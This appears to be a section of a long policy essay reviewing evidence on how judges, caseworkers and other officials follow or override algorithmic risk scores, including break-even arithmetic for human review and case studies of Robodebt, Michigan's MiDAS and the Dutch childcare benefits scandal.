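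Advice can match officials' professional intuition as well as their prejudices. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust.

Suppose an officer and a tool would independently choose the same street on 70 days out of 100, and the officer follows the tool only on those days. The agreement rate is 70%, but the tool has not changed any patrols. Selten and colleagues argue that when officers behave this way, those with good judgement can stop a faulty tool from doing harm, but a fair tool can do little about those with bad judgement. This is mostly a drawback for managers who hope to change thousands of decisions by moving a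 cut-off.

The finding on explanations is also a problem for anyone who hopes to restore control by making tools easier to understand. The officers could see why the system had made a recommendation, but they still decided whether to follow it based on whether they agreed with it. Explanations did not make officers more willing to change their minds in this experiment, though they may help with other things, such as answering a complaint.

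### A small push on many decisions

The largest of these experiments on professionals concerns hiring and lending, but its results also matter for public offices. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. The EU Policy Lab news article *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were "just as likely" to follow an AI whether or not its designers had made it fair. This comparison does not by itself show that they followed either kind most of the time.

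They did not. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by the same team (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), describes the experiment. The team first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. It then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among other facts, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, with help from one of the models or none, and earned more if the chosen applicant had performed well.

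Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either model, but those who had a model earned no more than those who had none. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Yet the models changed who got the jobs and loans. Without a model, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model replaced it with a preference for men and also led the professionals to discriminate against Italians. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their decisions as much with a model as without one.

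These results are compatible, because a weak influence adds up if it always pushes in the same direction. Imagine 1,000 choices between a man and an equally good woman, of which women would normally win 500. If a tool biased toward men changes one outcome in twenty, 50 women miss out on a job. Nobody in the personnel department has noticeably deferred to the tool, and a manager who reviewed the decisions one by one would find most of them reasonable, because the bias is visible only when all the decisions are counted together.

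The professionals also judged the fairness of their tools poorly. The team had told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals rated it as no less fair than other participants rated the fair model, according to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). Snow's interviewees mostly said that they combined a tool's advice with their own judgement, but they too may not have noticed in which direction it influenced them.

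### Following advice to avoid blame

All these experiments leave out the consequences an official faces for being wrong, which matter a great deal in public offices. A judge who releases a defendant against a tool's advice will look reckless if the defendant commits a crime. If the tool recommended release, the judge can put some of the blame on it. An official may therefore follow the tool even while understanding its faults.

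Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of deference in a change to bail hearings in Kentucky. Judges there already had access to a score that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require defendants with low or moderate scores to pay money to get out of jail. The score was calculated the same way as before, so the recommendation contained no new information about the defendant. If judges cared only about information, their decisions should not have changed.

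Albright compared defendants with low or moderate scores, whose cases now came with a recommendation, to high-scoring defendants, whose cases did not. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in the first group. Albright also compared very similar defendants, just below and just above the cut-off between moderate and high scores, before and after the change, and found an effect of around 40%.

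Part of this could be because the new policy also required judges to consider the score, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated from earlier decisions that judges had already used the score in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the rest, the recommendation by itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% among defendants near the cut-off. It also affected decisions about defendants whom judges could recognize as low-risk without a score. Among those who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, the share without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

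Albright argues that judges followed the recommendation because some of the blame for a mistake would then go to whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation but don't rule out other motives. Judges may have read the recommendation as what the state wanted and complied out of duty. Separating the two motives would require knowing what happened to judges whose decisions went badly. The effect also may not last. Stevenson found that the reform increased releases at first, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years.

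Recommendations influenced officials' decisions before machine learning. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which set out the sentence a case would normally get. People sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and these mistakes affected the actual sentence even when the cases were otherwise alike. This is closer to a proper field test of deference than any agreement rate, because the advice was wrong and real judges partly followed it. It also suggests that officials defer to a recommendation at least as much because it is official as because of the technology behind it.

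Fear of blame may instead lead officials to ignore a tool when newspapers are full of its failures, as they were in the Netherlands in early 2021. Employers also influence what feels safe. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Without such guidance, officials take a personal risk when they override a tool but usually not when they accept its advice.

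### What decides between deference, selective use and neglect

Whether officials defer to the tool depends largely on whether they have formed a view before they see its advice. The Dutch police officers had, and they used the tool to confirm it. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before thinking about the case, and use it more appropriately if they form an opinion first. An office can easily arrange this by hiding the score until the caseworker has entered a provisional decision. But a caseworker who has committed to an answer may look for reasons to keep it, so hiding the score would probably reduce blind deference but lead to some selective use of the advice.

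Officials may also defer to a tool because disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI. They corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort. Public offices often make disagreement harder in this way. Virginia, for example, requires written reasons for overrides. Such a rule makes officials think and leaves a record, but it also encourages agreement when an official can accept the advice with one click and has thirty files to finish. Asking for a short reason whether officials agree or disagree would remove the difference, but it would also slow everyone down.

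Officials seem most likely to neglect a tool when they have no reason to believe it is any good. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right, so they couldn't learn that the models' decisions would have earned them more. The cadets, by contrast, gave more weight to an adviser when they heard it had been extensively tested.

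Officials who at first ignore a tool can also come to defer to it if it proves accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more errors of automation bias with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The Dutch board members and the personnel staff in Italy and Germany were new to their tools, and none of these experiments followed anyone into a second year of use. The reluctance they recorded may therefore be more typical of an office in its first weeks with a tool than of one that has relied on the same tool for a decade.

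## Do officials improve on the tool when they override it?

An official who often overrides a tool does not necessarily make better decisions than one who always accepts its advice. Even a conscientious official who is good at spotting errors can end up making more mistakes than the tool would have made alone, because overriding correct advice can introduce more errors than overriding wrong advice fixes.

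### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice, such as whether to investigate a claim, and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer overrides wrong advice with probability *b* and right advice with probability *a*. In *N* cases, the reviewer corrects *N* × *e* × *b* errors and creates *N* × (1 − *e*) × *a* new ones. Review reduces the total only if

*b*/*a* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

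Reviewers can override a much larger share of wrong recommendations than of right ones and still add errors overall. An office might handle 10,000 cases a year with a tool that is wrong in 5% of them. If its reviewers override 40% of the wrong recommendations and 3% of the right ones, they correct 200 of the tool's 500 errors but turn 285 of its 9,500 right recommendations into new errors. The office ends up with 585 errors instead of 500. To break even, the reviewers would have to be 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and they are only about 13 times as likely.

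The table shows what the same reviewers would achieve with better and worse tools.

| Tool's error rate | Errors without review | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors after review | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 | 4 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 | 19 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 | 99 |

These reviewers are useful as long as the tool is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. Below that rate, there are so few errors to catch that the reviewers introduce more mistakes than they correct. The remaining errors are also likely to be harder to spot, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

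If the reviewers in the second row grew complacent and accepted everything, the office would make 85 fewer mistakes. Deference makes decisions less accurate only when most of the overrides it prevents would have been right. If all errors are equally bad, the formula simplifies to a rule that review helps when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 200 out of 485 are right, or 41%. A manager can check this by following up the overridden cases, without knowing how often the tool is wrong. The agreement rate doesn't show whether review helps. It is 95% in this office, the same as for Spanish police officers using VioGén.

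The result changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the tool recommends closing 10,000 reports of child abuse, and wrongly closing a report is five times as bad as a needless investigation. With the same override rates, the 200 corrected errors count for 1,000 and the 285 new ones for 285, so the review does much more good than harm. The break-even ratio falls from 19 to 3.8. If the tool instead recommends 10,000 investigations, the reviewers' mistakes are closing reports that needed investigation, and the ratio rises to 95. It can therefore make sense to allow overrides more easily in one direction than in the other, as the Spanish police do when they let officers raise a woman's risk level.

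### Bail judges and their tool

The formula requires knowing whether the official or the tool was right, which is impossible for defendants whom judges jail. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found a way around this problem for a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States.

The study covered 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. A points-based tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended jail for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

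A judge who is more lenient than the tool will override it often, but may still rank defendants' risk the same way. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) among those defendants with the misconduct expected among the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

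For this they needed to know how everyone below a given score would have behaved if released, including those the judges had jailed. The court assigned cases more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants, but some released little more than 70% and others over 95%. For each score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing. Kleinberg's simulation had instead relied mainly on released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed ones would have behaved.

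Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the judges had followed the tool's ranking. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

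The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, but it would have been an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the rate among those they jailed would have been about 9%. This figure is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% would change it a lot, but it suggests that the judges were, if anything, jailing the safer defendants.

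The tool's opacity does not explain these results, because the judges had all been trained in the scoring system and the report on each defendant listed every factor behind the scores. Fear of blame does not explain them either. Albright argues that judges risk more blame when they depart from a recommendation, which should discourage careless overrides.

The judges may have been pursuing goals that this comparison did not measure. The law in this city told them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and again with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. With the weights, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. A more sophisticated learned model would have beaten 95% of them,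 although its misconduct rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower than that of the points system.

### The judges who did better

The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and they did not differ noticeably in years of experience, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree. Judges with a background in law enforcement were less likely to beat the tool, and no other characteristic predicted performance. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so the difference was not just luck.

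To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate them and another to imitate the rest, using only the facts available to the tool. The two models performed almost equally well, but the better judges outperformed their model and the others did worse than theirs. The two groups must therefore have differed mainly in how they used information that the tool did not have.

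Some of this information was in the report on the defendant. Compared with the better judges, the weaker ones were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact helps much to predict misconduct. They were also more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that does help to predict it. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay. The more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

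The weaker judges also reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge saw a person arrested for murder, rape or another serious violent crime while on release from an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released that person. Over their next four shifts, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants they saw, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed. The tool rated most of the additional people jailed as low-risk, and misconduct among those released did not noticeably fall.

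The better judges may not have been better at prediction. They were more likely to order supervision, or treatment for drug or alcohol problems, and less likely to require money for release. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of the judges' success came from helping defendants rather than from choosing the right ones to release. A court should welcome either, but only better prediction would show that these judges knew when the tool was wrong.

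The group of better judges in these comparisons is also loosely defined as everyone the researchers could not classify, with at least 90% probability, as worse than the tool. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show how each one performed, so a chief judge who wanted to let only the best colleagues override the tool would have trouble identifying them.

### Caseworkers who used a score without following it

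Child protection scores usually predict something other than what officials have to decide. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 on the likelihood of being placed in foster care within two years. It did not use the new allegation and relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection, which the workers could look up themselves.

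The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. The team could see the score for randomly chosen families, and viewed it in at least 73% of these cases. Hospital records showed that children whose teams had access to the tool had 21% fewer admissions for injuries than the others, and scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on a combined index of harm.

The evidence for a benefit is fairly good but not overwhelming. The fall in injuries narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and none of the other five hospital measures in the index reaches it. The index itself does (p = 0.046), but the researchers had not specified in advance that they would combine the measures this way.

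The workers achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, rather than by obeying the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the children with high scores. When teams had the tool, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when they did not. The children whom teams with the tool decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards, which suggests that these teams were better at recognising who was safe.

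The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, workers wrote more about who else was in the family and who had custody, and more often used words that compare the present with the past, such as "new" and "prior". The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the team talked for at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's history freed workers to think about what had changed. But they concede that seeing any number on the screen might have been enough to remind workers to consider the history.

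The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because state law requires the county to investigate some allegations whatever the score. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the tool's favour, that children whom only the workers would have visited would have been no worse off without the visit. Even so, they estimated that the tool alone would have done no better than the workers with the tool, though the difference was too small to establish which was better.

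### What the caseworkers said to each other

A study of another Colorado county is less encouraging. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, which covered 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20, much like the one in the trial.

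Workers liked scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their decision, they usually looked for a reason it was wrong. They said the score gave too much weight to old problems, or could not reflect a recent divorce or a counsellor already working with the family. A high score changed the decision in only two cases, both times towards taking the report more seriously. Across all the reports, the team's decisions were not significantly linked to the scores.

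Some of these explanations were sound, since the score did leave out the new allegation. Others were guesses. One worker attributed a low score to the family having no history except a charge of driving under the influence, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. Some workers admitted they had not read the training materials. The study did not follow the children afterwards, so it cannot show whether the teams were right to keep to their decisions. It does show that being able to give a reason for an override is weak evidence that the override is correct.

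When workers saw the score may explain part of the difference between the counties. In Douglas County, workers were told to look at the score after they had discussed the case and reached an assessment. In Grimon and Mills's trial, a team member read the score out after the allegation, and then the team deliberated. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on advice they see before forming an opinion. The two studies also differed in other ways, and Eiermann and colleagues recorded meetings soon after the tool was introduced, so this explanation needs to be tested in a separate trial.

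Initial effects can also fade. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large western county where, because of a software accident, screening teams could see a score in the morning but not in the afternoon. In about 130,000 observations, access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports. It made no difference for higher-risk ones, and the effect weakened over time. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so these modest findings come partly from a developer of such software.

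Officials at a different stage of the process did follow the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors had the score alongside the usual records, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for the others. The evaluation also found fewer later reports of maltreatment and no sign that the score widened racial disparities.

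Here, unlike in Colorado, the benefit came with more intervention for the highest-ranked children. The improvement is harder to interpret because later reports are an imperfect measure of harm. In Grimon and Mills's trial, hospital admissions for injuries fell while the number of new reports hardly changed, and a child in foster care has different people around who might report a problem. But both trials suggest that giving officials a score can improve their decisions while leaving the decision to them.

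### Scores that were wrong by accident

None of these trials isolates the cases in which the tool was wrong, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to do so. For more than a year after the county introduced a risk score for its child-protection hotline in 2016, the fault caused some data to be entered into the calculation incorrectly, often as zeros, so the staff who decided which calls to investigate saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been.

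The workers' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores on their screens. Among children with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the rest. The results of the visits also supported these decisions. Social workers offered services to more than half of the visited children whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

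Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The tool flagged the highest-risk cases for investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They closed 34% of all flagged cases and 43% of those flagged by mistake because of the fault. Unless most of the flags were mistaken, workers were less than twice as likely to override a mistaken flag as a correct one, far below the ratio of 19 in the example above.

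That comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because a correctly calculated flag was not always good advice. A worker might rightly close a high-scoring case if the new allegation was trivial. The score at first also predicted whether anyone would report the child again. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's human services department, explains that the county dropped this part because a family could score high for reasons that had little to do with serious maltreatment.

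De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to their access to the original records, which still showed the correct information. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. This fits Bainbridge's worry that later recruits may lack the skill to notice when something is wrong. The study could not test that worry because its data ended in 2017.

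The fault is also a special sort of error, because anyone who opened the file could see that a family had a long history which the score did not reflect. A learned model makes most of its mistakes with accurate data, because some children with unremarkable records come to harm and many with alarming ones do not. Officials may be good at catching errors that are visible in the file but no better than the tool at avoiding mistakes when the data are accurate.

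### What managers knew in Peru

An experiment in Peru tested what an institution loses when it removes people's judgment altogether. The country's environmental enforcement agency had a backlog of cases against companies, and in 2023 it built rule-based software to distribute them among its legal analysts. The software took account of each case's complexity and deadline and evened out the workload. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports on a trial with 1,405 cases and 95 analysts, in which the software assigned cases to some analysts and managers assigned them to the rest, as before.

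Analysts whose cases came from the software finished 5 percentage points fewer of them on time than analysts whose cases came from managers. The managers' rate was about 40%, so using the software reduced the number of cases finished on time by about one-eighth. Fines and appeal results were similar, which suggests that the managers' analysts were not finishing faster by doing worse work.

The managers, who had been giving complicated cases to experienced analysts, knew who wrote well, who understood the mining or fishing industry, and who was reliable under pressure. None of this was in the agency's data. When the agency ran the software, the plan also had to include 34 analysts, out of 104, who had not yet been hired.

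The same software worked better in a more modest role, suggesting dates by which analysts should finish each stage of some cases. This raised timely completion by about 4 points, mainly where managers had assigned the cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León caution that they tested one system in an unusually busy period, and that software whose assignments managers could override might have done better. Their trial is still good evidence that distributing work evenly and transparently can be less productive than relying on what a manager knows.

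### Why the results differ

Part of the contrast between the judges and the caseworkers comes from what the researchers measured. The bail study compared judges who had a tool with the tool alone, on the outcome the tool was built to predict. The Colorado trial compared workers with and without a tool, on an outcome the tool predicted only indirectly. If Grimon and Mills had judged the workers by how closely they followed the score, the workers would have looked careless, because they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones. The bail study does not show how the judges would have done without their tool, and they might have done even worse.

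But the officials also differed in what information they had. The bail judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and in which they rarely asked questions. Beyond what the tool had, they had few useful facts and several misleading ones. The hotline teams had the allegation itself, which was the most important fact in many cases. The Peruvian managers had years of small observations about their staff.

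The judges also got poor feedback. They could never learn whether someone they had jailed would have behaved well if released, and the failures they did see often resulted from a colleague's decision. A manager in Peru, by contrast, could watch an analyst struggle with a case and choose someone else next time. The feedback caseworkers get falls somewhere in between. Families often return (the average child in the Colorado trial was the subject of 2.2 reports), but a family that never returns may be safe or just unnoticed.

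Having time and deciding as a group probably matter too, although the evidence is thinner. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report, and in the Colorado trial the tool helped most when discussions were long. Those teams also had to agree unanimously, so a member still shaken by the previous day's case had to persuade several colleagues, whereas a bail judge decides alone. But teams made every decision in the trial, so it could not compare teams with individuals, and larger teams did not clearly keep children safer than smaller ones. In Douglas County, working in a group mostly meant explaining the score away together.

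The two most detailed studies lead to opposite advice about whether to give the tool officials' private information. Angelova and colleagues suggest that designers include the facts that the best judges use, such as a defendant's mental health or means. Grimon and Mills think their tool may have worked well because it used only the family's history, so workers knew what information they could add. A tool with more information will make fewer errors, so under the break-even formula its reviewers will have to be more selective about overriding it, and they will have less information of their own to go on. For bail, where most judges misuse what they know, putting the facts into the tool seems the better choice. The case for leaving information to the workers is stronger for a hotline, where the decisive fact may be something a teacher told them on the phone that morning.

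## Can institutions see when their tools go wrong?

An override corrects one decision, but a faulty tool can repeat the same mistake in thousands of files, and somebody has to notice the pattern before anyone can repair the tool. Australia's Robodebt, one of the largest failures on record, came from a rule that anyone could have checked with a calculator, which suggests that poor visibility is not the main obstacle to such repairs. Step (3) of the paradox attributes the problem to visibility, since people cannot correct decisions if they cannot see how those decisions are made. If that were the main obstacle, the worst failures should involve learned models, and institutions should quickly repair tools that run on simple rules.

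### A rule that anyone could read

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year. From July 2015 to November 2019, an automated system, soon known as Robodebt, spread each figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It then compared the average with what the person had reported at the time. If the average was higher and the person did not explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

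Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit of $500 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. While on the benefit, she truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year, but not when she left. The system spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives an income of $1,000 a fortnight and would have entitled her to a benefit of only $50. It calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

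Income averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the government's own data showed that only around 5% of people on the main unemployment and student benefits had a stable income over a financial year.

Deanna Amato, a student who had worked in a café, took the government to court over one of these debts. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) sets out how officials calculated it. They spread her $24,811 pay evenly across the 2011–12 financial year, at $949.05 a fortnight, and decided in 2018 that she owed $2,924.28 plus a penalty. Their letters went to an address she had left in 2014. She learned of the debt in January 2019, when her accountant told her the government had taken her tax refund.

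Officials had reviewed this case. One checked the file and telephoned twice before confirming the debt. When Amato complained, another did a quality check, found that the calculation started two weeks too early, and reduced the debt to $2,504.42, a figure still based on averages. The department asked her employer for its records only after she sued, and they arrived within a week. She had received $1.48 too much in one fortnight and $486.64 too little in two others.

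Both officials could see exactly where the figure came from. But their manual told them to treat the average as accurate enough if the person could not be reached or did not explain the difference. So they checked whether the calculation followed the manual, and it was neither official's job to ask whether the manual was right.

### What the Australian government knew

Officials had received warnings before the system existed. In late 2014 the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, described its idea to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy. Lawyers there replied that averaging might not be lawful, and policy staff added that it could produce wrong debts. According to a later royal commission report, quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), two ministers received a memo in February 2015 stating that the plan would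 need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month left out averaging and wrongly stated that the method of assessing income would not change, so Cabinet approved the system without learning its central rule.

The design then cut off most of the information that would have exposed the mistake. Officials used to review about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week and leaving people to prove their innocence. Its website had told people to keep payslips for six months, but the department was now asking about earnings from up to five years earlier. It left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact.

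This reversed burden of proof treated people unfairly and hid errors from the department, because a false debt that nobody disputed looked the same as a real one. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The notices did not explain the calculation, so even people who suspected a mistake had trouble identifying it.

Some people still challenged their debts successfully. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the judgment that approved a settlement for the victims, Murphy (2021) counted about 29 tribunal decisions up to May 2017 that rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The government neither followed these decisions nor appealed against them, although an appeal could have settled whether the system was lawful. Newspapers had also been reporting many cases of false debts since December 2016.

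The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the system in early 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal. The Commission cleared four other people and did not refer either official for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

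Murphy had seen little evidence that those in charge actually knew the system was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The later inquiries showed that this was too generous to some of them, but it may still be fair to many others. Knowledge inside the government was very uneven, as some officials had the legal advice while Cabinet and the Ombudsman received misleading accounts of the system.

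Amato's case ended the system. The government's own Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and the government conceded the case in November, almost five years after the first legal warning. By then it had wrongly claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected $751 million of it.

The same welfare system had another faulty rule. When a payslip covered parts of two reporting periods, officials spread the earnings across both, including days the person had not worked. In an example in the Parliamentary Library's *Miscalculation*, this lowered someone's benefit over two fortnights from $526.50 to $463.80, so a review would have found a debt of $62.70. The Parliamentary Library stresses that this method was different from Robodebt's. The agency dropped it in 2020, and the Ombudsman found it unlawful in 2023, according to the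 University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025).

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency failed to see its errors in much the same way. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decided who qualified for benefits and which recipients had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS identified 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state reviewed some of these cases, it found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The agency's own *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in a further batch, the agency reversed 47.5% of the findings it had reviewed by May 2017.

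The agency had an early sign of trouble in its appeals. The state auditor found that appeals had upheld the accusation in only 8% of cases. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) treats this as a 92% error rate. That overstates what appeals alone can show, since innocent people are more likely to appeal, but losing more than nine appeals in ten is still good reason to check the cases nobody appealed. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they could not appeal in time and, as in Australia, had no good way to report that the tool was wrong.

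Local reporters publicised the false accusations, and the agency announced that its employees would double-check the software's findings from the autumn of 2015, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). These checks came about two years after the first accusations. The agency kept the software, though, and in December 2023 was still waiting to replace its "antiquated" system, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

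In its reply to the auditor, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said that nobody had programmed MiDAS to let the agency rule on some types of pandemic fraud, such as false documents, or impose the penalties. This time the agency knew exactly what was wrong, but it still couldn't make its own software do what it wanted.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority did use a learned model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes as scoring applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including a second nationality. Dutch News (2021) reported Amnesty's finding that the model also gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens.

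The model selected applications for scrutiny, and officials handled every later step. Over six years they wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families fell into debt. The scandal became public in 2019, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

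The tax authority could have found the learned rule's most obvious fault without understanding the rule, because nationality was on the list of inputs. It should have deleted its data on dual nationality in January 2014, but still had about 1.4 million people registered as dual nationals in May 2018, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*. When the regulator investigated, the tax authority at first denied keeping such a register. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, complained of being misled several times. A parliamentary inquiry found that authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it, according to the AI Incident Database.

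The courts did not provide the missing check either. The Council of State, which hears final appeals in such cases, upheld judgments against the parents, as Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) notes. Parents could therefore follow every required step, reach the highest court and lose, without anyone in authority concluding that the accusations were unsound.

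### How much opacity adds

Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), who edited *Algorithmic Rule*, a book on automated government in Sweden, blame most such scandals on institutions that were unprepared for algorithms or failed to take responsibility for them, rather than on the technology. The three cases support this. In Australia, officials lost control of a simple rule because they ignored warnings, cut off feedback and made the public prove the errors. In the Netherlands, a learned model harmed parents even though its list of inputs was easy to read.

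But scandals are a biased sample of failures, because a fault can become a scandal only if it is simple enough for a claimant, a lawyer or a journalist to demonstrate. Amato's lawyers needed payslips and basic arithmetic. The man in Nissewaard with a fraud score of 0.80 would have had to show that 500 decision trees had treated him wrongly, and he might not have known that he had a score. Unreadable models may fail just as often as simple ones, but fewer people can prove it.

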